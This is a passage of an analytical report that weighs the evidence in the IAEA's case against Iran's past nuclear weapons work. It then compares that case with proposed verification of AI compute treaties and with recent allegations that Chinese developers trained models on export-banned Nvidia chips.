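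The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. The absence of the chemicals is weaker evidence than it appears, because the refurbishment could have removed them along with any traces of a weapons experiment. The agency did not conclude that Iran had carried out hydrodynamic tests there, but said that the building work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

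### The final assessment of 2015

The IAEA gained access to Parchin as part of a settlement. In July 2015, as Iran and six powers concluded a deal limiting its nuclear programme, Iran and the IAEA agreed a timetable for answering all the questions raised in 2011. The agency issued its report in December.

The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It found no credible sign of any such work after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

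Several parts of the 2011 case had weakened. The agency judged the green salt process to be technically flawed and much worse than the processes Iran used in its declared plants. Either a forger who knew little chemistry or a military team cut off from the civilian experts might have produced it. The agency also downgraded one of its indicators for work on a neutron source, the component that starts the chain reaction. It found nothing it could trace directly to bomb designs from the smuggling network.

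The files had also named three workshops as makers of parts for the missile project, and Iran had earlier refused to let inspectors see them. In 2015 Iran let the agency visit two and provided a video of the outside of the third, which had closed. The workshops' features and capabilities matched the files. This match is better evidence than a list of names, because whoever wrote the files had to know what equipment the workshops contained. An intelligence service with an agent inside could still have known that, and the visits did not show that the workshops had made warhead parts.

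The Board then closed its consideration of the matter. Iran has since treated that decision as clearing it of the accusations, although the agency had rejected Iran's denial that it ever ran a coordinated project.

### The archive and the warehouse

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took records about the AMAD Plan. Three months later Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that the archive contained 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. Israel shared it with other governments and the IAEA, which holds all of it, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

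The archive's agreement with the 2004 files was not decisive evidence that either was genuine. If the two collections had reached the agency independently, agreement on many details would strongly suggest that both were genuine. But some critics already suspected Israel of forging the earlier files, and a forger would make sure that a second set matched the first. To persuade these critics, the agency needed evidence that did not come from documents.

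That evidence came from a different Israeli accusation. On 27 September 2018 Netanyahu told the United Nations General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, and had started to remove it. He showed a photograph and urged the IAEA to go there at once. Inspectors took samples at the site in February 2019, more than four months after the speech.

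The public accusation gave Iran plenty of time to clean up the site, though Netanyahu said Iran had begun emptying the warehouse in August, so even a prompt visit might have missed the containers. The agency used satellite images to follow containers moving to and from the site between 2010 and 2018. The images corroborated the claim that Iran had moved containers, but could not show what was inside them.

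The samples contained particles of processed uranium. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors also found such particles in 2020, after long delays over access, at a site in Varamin and at the one called "Marivan". Iran had demolished the buildings at a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that nothing was left to sample.

The agency concluded that Varamin had been a pilot plant for converting uranium from one chemical form to another, and that Iran had moved its equipment to Turquzabad. According to Albright and colleagues' summary of the agency's findings, the operators had sorted the equipment by contamination, packed it into 13 containers and labelled five of them essential. The Jerusalem Post reports that the most contaminated of those five held small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

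Iran said that Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The IAEA found no trace of the salt. Iran replied in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that this did not prove the salt had never been there. Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial area with stores for detergents, food, tyres and scrap metal, and said that workers had dismantled the containers on site.

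Iran offered no ordinary source for the uranium and blamed sabotage. That is conceivable, since Israeli agents who could remove an archive from Tehran could presumably have left contaminated dust there. But Iran said only that its security services had found "clues", and promised to provide documents later. It also objected that the agency had given it no data to support the claim that particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as particles from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared site in Tehran. If the signatures do match, a saboteur would have needed uranium from that laboratory or a very close copy.

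The agency's view of the laboratory changed more than once. In 2011 it measured 19.8 kg less uranium there than the 270.7 kg declared, a gap of about 7%. In 2014 it decided that the amount involved was within the uncertainty of such measurements. By 2025 it believed that Iran had made about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal in experiments there and could not determine where the metal had gone. The gap was evidence of hidden uranium only when combined with other information, because a laboratory that had hidden nothing could have produced the same figures.

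### The finding of June 2025

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts that in November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of the outstanding questions. The agency delivered it on 31 May 2025, concluding that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, and possibly other places, had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that some of this work used undeclared nuclear material, and that Iran stored material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

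The assessment was also more specific about weapons work than the 2015 assessment. Albright and colleagues, who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, list its main claims. At least twice in 2003, Iran drilled and processed natural uranium at Lavisan-Shian to make neutron sources, and it tested some of them in small implosion systems. It carried out four full-scale hemispherical implosion tests at Marivan. It also planned to test a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of weapons-grade material, but the agency did not know whether the test took place.

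In 2015 the agency considered part of the neutron source evidence weaker than it had before. It received Israel's archive before making its later assessment, so its renewed confidence probably depends heavily on material from Israel.

The Board did not need those claims to find Iran non-compliant. In his statement to the Board on 9 June, Grossi emphasised that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at each of three undeclared locations (IAEA, 2025). On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. The Board had acted on similar grounds against North Korea in 1993.

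Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

### Iran's charge against the agency

Iran had already published a reply to the May report on 3 June. Iran argued that the main assessments were "entirely derived" from Israeli documents, and that Israel was an enemy that had killed Iranian scientists. It also said that the Board had closed these questions in 2015, and that the agency had made new allegations about neutron sources and uranium cylinders without first raising them with Iran.

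The first complaint is partly right. Israel supplied the archive and publicised Turquzabad, and the agency used photographs of supposed neutron detectors that Iran says were not authentic. But the agency's inspectors collected the uranium particles themselves. Israel told them where to look, but that would explain the particles only if Israel had also planted them.

The argument about 2015 is weaker. The Board closed an agenda item based on the evidence it had at the time, but Iran still had to declare its nuclear material, and the agency later found uranium at places Iran had not declared.

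The complaint about procedure is the most serious if it is accurate. In 2014 the Secretariat promised that its first step in following up would always be to engage the state. Raising a new charge for the first time in a final report breaks that promise, even if the charge is true. The agency would answer that Iran had obstructed it for years with inaccurate and contradictory explanations. The agency also said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions it planned to ask. Iran called this slander. If the agency is right, Iran could have prepared its answers before hearing the questions, which is a reason not to reveal every detail early.

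After the strikes, Iranian media and foreign critics also claimed that software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to intelligence services, had shaped the agency's finding. The agency did use Palantir software to organise and connect its information, as Bloomberg reported in 2018. At the United Nations, Grossi denied that the agency blindly followed an AI platform, but he did not explain how the software ranked leads. The software could have influenced which sites the agency looked at first, but it cannot account for the uranium found in the samples. Israel's archive and Netanyahu's speech are enough to explain the agency's interest in these sites.

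Iran also accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. Grossi replied that military action was a political decision unrelated to the report. Israel must have planned an operation of that size long before the vote. A few days into the bombing, Grossi also told CNN that the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. In its May report, the agency had likewise found no credible indications that a structured undeclared programme was still operating.

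Israel, which had provided much of the evidence against Iran, went to war with it in June 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Other accused states may now worry that what they show inspectors could help an attacker choose targets.

### Which claims have separate support

The table shows which parts of the case someone other than the accusing governments has confirmed and which still depend on those governments.

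| Claim | Separate support | What still rests on undisclosed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Iran handled undeclared uranium | The agency's own samples from Turquzabad and Varamin | Much of the detail about the plant and its equipment |
| Iran developed fast detonators and multipoint initiation | Iranian conference papers, and devices that Iran showed inspectors | The hemispherical version and its link to a warhead |
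| A foreign weapons specialist worked in Iran | The man himself, and Iran's confirmation | Any help he gave with a bomb |
| Iran put a large cylinder in a building at Parchin | Satellite images from several sources | Any nuclear-related test inside it |
| Engineers redesigned a missile nose for a warhead | Two workshops that match the files | The design work |
| Iran modelled a nuclear explosion | Iranian papers that share some text and figures with the intelligence | The models of a complete device |
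| Iran made and tested neutron sources | A possible gap in one laboratory's uranium accounts | Almost everything else |

Evidence from outside the 2004 files and the archive is strongest on materials, people and equipment, and weakest on what Iran intended to do with them. Intent matters most for an accusation of weapons work, and most of the evidence for it comes from the files and the archive.

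Those files are probably mostly genuine. Forgers would have needed to describe real workshops, predict that Iran would later admit to the initiation technology, and lead inspectors to places that turned out to contain uranium. A well-informed intelligence service might manage any one of these, but it would have had to do all three over 15 years. Individual pages could still be false. The claim that Iran tested neutron sources needs more support than the claim that it had a weapons project before 2004.

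### The position in late 2026

On 2 July 2025, Iran signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. That September it agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but it ended the arrangement on 20 November, according to the agency's latest report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The referral was for the breach found in 2025, but by then a more urgent question had arisen. Before the strikes Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium,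 so

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

or enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of it is at one site, but it has not been able to check.

Iran has also not let inspectors see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, and the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the latest quarter. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports the agency's statement of 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The agency would have to say the same about an innocent state that kept its inspectors out, so the statement is not evidence of diversion.

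Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that at the Board on 19 November, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran could reduce much of the uncertainty by letting inspectors weigh and sample the remaining uranium, although some may be under rubble. The questions about 2003 would take longer to answer, because Iran has demolished or altered most of the buildings and some of the people who worked there are dead.

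## Checking accusations about AI computing power

The IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium before the strikes because Iran had a legal duty to declare it. No state has a similar duty to declare its AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems and the calculations done on them. No treaty limits AI compute and no inspectorate counts it. All schemes for doing so are still proposals, mostly from researchers who have borrowed heavily from nuclear safeguards.

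Governments already make accusations about compute, but under national law. American export controls bar Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its most advanced chips to China. In 2026 American officials accused two Chinese developers of using them anyway.

### Why the proposals count chips

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. This takes data, algorithms and an enormous amount of calculation. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but the calculation requires chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are therefore easier than data or algorithms to put under controls that other states can check.

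Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper acknowledges that China is building its own chip supply chain. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans because it fears human extinction.

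*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for the secret data centres that house them. Covert sites may be hard to detect, partly because developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many small sites. A verifier that had counted chips at the factory could look for missing ones, as the IAEA does with uranium.

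Counting chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Work that takes 1,000 chips now would take about 37 after three years (1,000 ÷ 3³), so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limits. Partly for this reason, MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms. But a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research, so it is harder to detect than a hall full of chips.

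### What outsiders can see of a data centre

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues measure sites in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and expect one with more than 10,000 to stand out in satellite images because of its size, electrical substation and heat. The largest sites need transmission lines like those that serve aluminium smelters. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

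The research group Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and company statements to estimate the power of the largest AI data centres. Cooling equipment is especially useful because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. An analyst can roughly estimate a site's power by counting the cooling fans outside the building and estimating how much heat each can remove. The result can easily be wrong by a wide margin, because images do not show how fast the fans turn and operators install spare units. For a secret site, analysts would also have no permits or company statements to check the estimate against.

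Outside evidence shows much less about a data center's use than about its size. A large, well-cooled building would look much the same whether its machines were training a model, answering users' questions or keeping a bank's accounts.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ways of hiding even a large site. A state could build it underground, pump the heat into a lake, or put it inside a power station, where its electricity use would stand out less. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre.

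Customs and banking records can show chips arriving. A sudden surge in a country's imports, well beyond what its known data centres need, would be suspicious. But a buyer can use shell companies or older chips, or buy from a domestic manufacturer. Buyers can also resell chips, which keep their value, so import records may not show who has them now.

Developers sometimes reveal their own hardware. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) found an advertisement in which the Chinese company Z.ai boasted that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. Epoch's best guess is that Chinese developers use domestic chips fairly often to run models but rarely for the first, largest stage of training. The advertisements don't show how many chips any developer has. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication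 of what hardware was used for at least 40% of leading models, so a developer's silence about its chips is very weak evidence that it is hiding something.

### How many chips would break the limit

MIRI's draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. An operation is one basic calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Developers already exceed the upper limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴.

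An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second. If 1,000 of them run at full speed, they do

1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.89 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

and the time needed to reach the limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.01 million seconds ≈ 11.7 days

In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At half speed, the run would take a little over three weeks. Each chip draws 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so 1,000 chips need about 1.4 megawatts. The last column of the table shows how Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images for checking another country's chips.

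| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Approximate power | Usefulness of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 140 MW | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 14 MW | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 1.4 MW | Some use, but unreliable |
| 100 | 117 days | 140 kW | None |
| 16 | 2 years | 22 kW | None |

A site drawing 140 megawatts needs its own substation and a lot of cooling, so an analyst should be able to find it in commercial satellite images. A thousand H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which is no more than a large hospital can draw, and their roughly 30 racks would fit on part of one floor of an ordinary building. An analyst would probably not spot them in images, so a failed search would barely lower the odds that they exist. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the same amount of computing power would be even harder to find.

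The time column shows a different problem at the largest sites. A centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit in an afternoon and spend the rest of the year on permitted work. Satellite images would show its location and approximate size, but those would be the same whether or not it cheated. Besides finding the small sites, verifiers would need to know what the chips at the large ones were doing.

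### Blackwell chips in Chinese models

The recent accusations concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers had installed the chips in data centres in countries where the sale was legal, waited for the equipment companies' inspections, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Nvidia called the smuggling claims "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

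On 23 February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Telegraph India carried the story as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, which reports that the official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, and the Chinese embassy in Washington criticised export controls in general, but neither denied the specific claim.

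It is unclear whether the official's statement was independent of the December report. Government sources may have briefed The Information, or the same informants may have spoken to both. The official named a region, Inner Mongolia, which gave outsiders somewhere to look, but a picture of a data centre there could not show which chips it contained.

The official also said that the United States expected DeepSeek to remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. If outsiders had found no indicators, the government could have said that DeepSeek had removed them. A prediction like this protects an accusation from one of the few tests that outsiders can run.

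In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, similarly accused another developer, Moonshot AI. He wrote that it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 is a Blackwell product. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Kratsios cited American intelligence. Kratsios did not publish any of that intelligence.

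### Testing the accusation from the models themselves

Both developers publish the weights of their models, and in November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, used those weights as evidence. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers that depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on how many processor cores the chip has. Some of these numbers hardly change during training, so an analyst can try different seeds and core counts until one combination reproduces them.

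The group found that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. Two matched versions with 148 cores and four matched versions with 152, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*.

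The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and hardware, and a search that large can produce a match by luck. Six trillion is about 2⁴², so the search could be expected to reproduce about 42 bits by chance, which is roughly a dozen numbers at four bits each. A row of weights in a large model usually has thousands of numbers, so coincidence can't explain the results in Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, which reports that a physical Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows tested in one DeepSeek model, 445 of them exactly, and that an H100 could not.

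This evidence is also independent of the American intelligence, because an informant's lie or a misread intercept could not have put the pattern into files that DeepSeek published. The researchers knew of the accusation before they started, but the test leaves little room for their expectations to affect the result.

The finding supports only part of the officials' allegations. The random numbers show which kind of chip generated the model's starting weights. A developer could generate those weights on one machine and train the model on another, though it would have little reason to. The paper states that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located", how the companies got access to them, or whether anybody broke export rules.

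Location matters because Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* says that renting Blackwells in another country currently appears to be legal. A model trained in a rented Malaysian data centre would have the same pattern as one trained on smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia, so the pattern is almost no help in telling the two apart. Kratsios's wording covers both possibilities. If Moonshot "acquired" servers, it may have broken the rules, but if it only "accessed" them in Thailand, whether it did may depend on who owned them.

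The Vanguard reported earlier that Blackwell chips were visible on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. This suggests the chips may be in China, but China Telecom also runs networks abroad, and the report did not connect the chips to any of the six models.

The study itself also warrants caution. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but did not name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. According to Soha, the public code in mid-November covered five sets of weights and left out two of the six accused models. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. These gaps are easier to close than those in the official accusations, because anyone with the published weights and a rented chip can try to repeat the tests.

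The method can't always tell legal chips from illegal ones either. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* notes that the H100, H800 and H200, all from Nvidia's previous generation, leave the same pattern. The US government has treated these three chips differently, so a match would not show whether a sale was lawful. The method also works only on models with published weights, and many leading companies keep theirs secret. It may not work for long even on open models, since a developer who has read the study can generate the starting numbers on an ordinary processor.

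Estimates of total smuggling vary widely. According to Fernholz, Epoch AI estimated that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to disguise their destination. MIRI estimated in a 2025 paper that smugglers had brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s. The two estimates do not count quite the same thing.

### How the proposals differ

Researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance with a future agreement, which differ mostly in how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods this way. A state can use five without the suspected state's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial records. Three need access to data centres, chip factories or developers' offices. The last two, tracking a chip's location and having it report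 forbidden uses automatically, depend on chipmakers.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "layers", each of which could in principle catch a violation by itself:

1. Security features inside the chips log what the chips do.
2. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips, for confidential analysis.
3. Sensors measure physical quantities such as power, and a trusted computer repeats some of the declared work to check it.
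4. Staff can report violations through protected channels.
5. Verifiers interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies collect their own information.

The last three need little new technology. The authors expect that a determined state could get round the first three until engineers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements.

They call the layers "largely independent", but some could fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation. If all six are independent, the chance that a violation goes undetected is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But if a state staffs its secret project only with loyal people, whistleblowing and interviews could both fail, and spies would have fewer people to recruit. Counting those three layers as one raises the chance to 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

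Harack and colleagues assume the worst, including that developers can train a model across scattered small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. They still think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort, though not today. Their scheme needs special checking devices in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have examined and trust. Rules on AI in weapons would remain very hard to check.

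| Proposal | Main approach | Role of outside evidence | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten methods, sorted by the access they need | Finds large sites and unusual imports | Partly now |
| Scher and Thiergart | Follow chips from the factory and inspect where they are | Secondary to tracking chips | Inspections at once, if states agree |
| Baker and colleagues | Six overlapping layers | Supplement only | Staff-based layers first |
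| Harack and colleagues | Checking devices and a shared, trusted data centre | Shows the broad shape of a state's investment | After a few years' work |
| Scher and colleagues | Move chips to declared, monitored sites | Checks declarations of large sites | Largest sites from the first day |

Several of these proposals include some form of compute accounting, in which a verifier adds up all the hours that a site's chips could have worked and subtracts the hours it has checked. What remains has to be too little for a violation. The margin is small. At full speed, 10²⁴ operations take about 281,000 H100-hours. A centre with 10,000 chips has

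10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours a month

so a forbidden run would use about 3.9% of one month's capacity, and about 0.4% at a centre ten times as large. The operator could spread the run over several months and make the monthly share smaller still. For comparison, the IAEA eventually accepted a gap of about 7% in the uranium at one Iranian laboratory as within the uncertainty of measurement. An unexplained gap of that size at the 10,000-chip centre would leave room for almost two forbidden runs a month.

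### Article X of MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's proposal has the most detailed rules for handling an accusation. A Coalition Technical Body would serve as the inspectorate, under an Executive Council initially made up of only the United States and China. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

Under Article X, member states would watch one another with their own satellites and intelligence services and pass information to the technical body. They would promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means or conceal anything from them, much as under older arms-control treaties. The article does not require any state to spy, on the expectation that every state will have enough reason to do so anyway.

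Article X also covers whistleblowers, including employees, contractors, suppliers and officials. They could report anonymously, and any contract forbidding them to report would be void. States could not punish them or their families and would have to offer them asylum and safe travel. The drafters note that the nuclear treaties contain no such protection.

Whistleblower protection would probably work better for people who can leave the country than for those who can't. A government running a secret training project is already breaking the treaty, and may be willing to commit another offence by arresting an engineer. Wasil and colleagues warn that such a government might simply stop its staff from contacting a verifier. They suggest regular in-person interviews, which would let an engineer talk without having to ask for a meeting.

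Any state could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Once the Council agreed, the accused state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other states could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to accept the inspectors. No state would have to allow more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

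Twenty-four hours' notice leaves little time to clear out a uranium plant, but plenty to move a small group of chips. An eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the 125 servers holding 1,000 chips weigh about 16 tonnes and fit in a single lorry. Vehicle searches could stop the chips from leaving only after the watchers arrived. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's discussion, during which the accused state might already know of the request. A separate dispute procedure gives an accused state five days to explain itself. By the time inspectors entered, the chips might be gone, with only an unusually large power supply left in the room.

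The limit of 20 inspections a year would also make it hard to find hidden chips without good tips. If 400 buildings in a country could each hold 1,000 chips and only one did, inspecting 20 of them at random in a year would have a 5% chance of finding it. Inspections would therefore be useful mainly for following up intelligence, as they have been in nuclear cases.

### When the accused is on the Council

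The Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either of its two members, the United States and China, could block an inspection of its own sites or an ally's. The drafters say they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

Perhaps neither power would sign without a veto. The draft also lets each of them use other means of checking, including permanent monitoring of declared sites and its own intelligence. Refusing an inspection would be somewhat informative, and the draft would allow sanctions or even force against a state on "credible evidence" of forbidden work. But an innocent government might also refuse, for instance to protect a military computer centre, and the accuser would then have to choose between dropping the matter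 and threatening force. Inspections are meant to offer a step between the two.

The limit of 20 inspections already protects a state from harassment, and preventing harassment is the best reason for a veto. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia gave each side up to 18 inspections a year by right, although only at declared bases. MIRI's draft could similarly let each power use its 20 inspections without the other's vote. Removing the accused from the vote would be a milder change, but it would work only on a larger Council, because with two members the accuser would vote alone.

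The rule on sharing information has a similar problem. Under Article X, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If the United States sent the body a satellite picture of a secret Chinese site, or a Chinese engineer reported the site to it, China would be entitled to see the picture or the report.

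Another paragraph of Article X requires the body to protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary. The draft does not specify which rule takes precedence. Even if the body removed the engineer's name, details in the report could still identify the engineer, so the promise of anonymity would do little to reassure the people it is most meant for.

The drafters chose the rule because neither power would trust a body that might be hiding something from it, and each would want to draw its own conclusions from the raw data. This is a good argument for sharing inventories, sensor readings and inspection results, which come from the states' own declared sites, but a much weaker one for sharing tips, which lose their value if the accused sees them too early. The drafters themselves say that the body must reassure intelligence services that sharing information with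 it carries minimal risk. Carnegie and Carson's work on the IAEA suggests that governments share more when an organisation can keep their secrets, so they would probably share very little with this body.

The intelligence services' "originator control principle", which the draft cites elsewhere as a precedent, offers a solution. Under it, nobody passes on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. If the principle applied to tips, the body could receive an accusation without sending it straight to the accused. Until then, a Chinese whistleblower would be safest going directly to the American government, which the draft allows, and an American one could go to China. Whichever government received the evidence would then have to persuade the other to vote for an inspection, which would be hard to do without showing some of it.

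### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Much of the language in these proposals comes from nuclear safeguards, and the comparison is useful for chips as physical objects. AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that they are expensive, few companies can make them, and a state needs many of them for the activity that worries its rivals. The IAEA already watches uranium with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues, and similar equipment could monitor the entrances of a data centre. Nuclear rivals have also sometimes accepted intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union's successor states carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the START I treaty.

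Harack and colleagues think that if states agreed to share AI knowledge or pool their resources, they could check one another about as well as they do in civilian nuclear energy. But the researchers think rules about what computers may calculate pose a new problem and are largely unverifiable today.

The main difference from nuclear inspections is that computing leaves almost no trace. Inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad months after Iran had removed the containers, and the age of North Korea's plutonium revealed operations it had not declared. When a training run ends, an operator can delete the files, and the chips look the same as before. The patterns in the Chinese models are a rare exception, and they survived only because nobody expected a search for them and the developers published the weights.

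The IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for a bomb has hardly changed in decades, whereas the amount of computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can also copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with uranium. A verifier who arrived after a forbidden training run might have to find a file that fits on a pocket-sized drive.

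Inspections of data centres can also expose more kinds of secrets than inspections of uranium plants, where the operator mainly has to protect the design of its equipment. A data centre's machines may hold a company's most valuable product, its customers' private data and, in some cases, military work. An innocent state therefore has a stronger reason to refuse entry, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of cheating than it is for a nuclear site. Proposals such as the shared data centre are meant to let inspectors check the work without revealing it, but rival governments have not yet used any of them.

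Checking a state's initial inventory would also be harder under a compute treaty than it was for the IAEA in North Korea, because an undeclared chip leaves no waste to sample. Inspectors would mostly have to compare each state's declaration with manufacturers' sales records, which would list a smuggled chip in the wrong country or under the wrong owner. If smugglers have brought 100,000 H100s into China, which is MIRI's lower estimate, those chips could fill 100 rooms with 1,000 chips each, and each room could exceed the proposed limit in less than two weeks.
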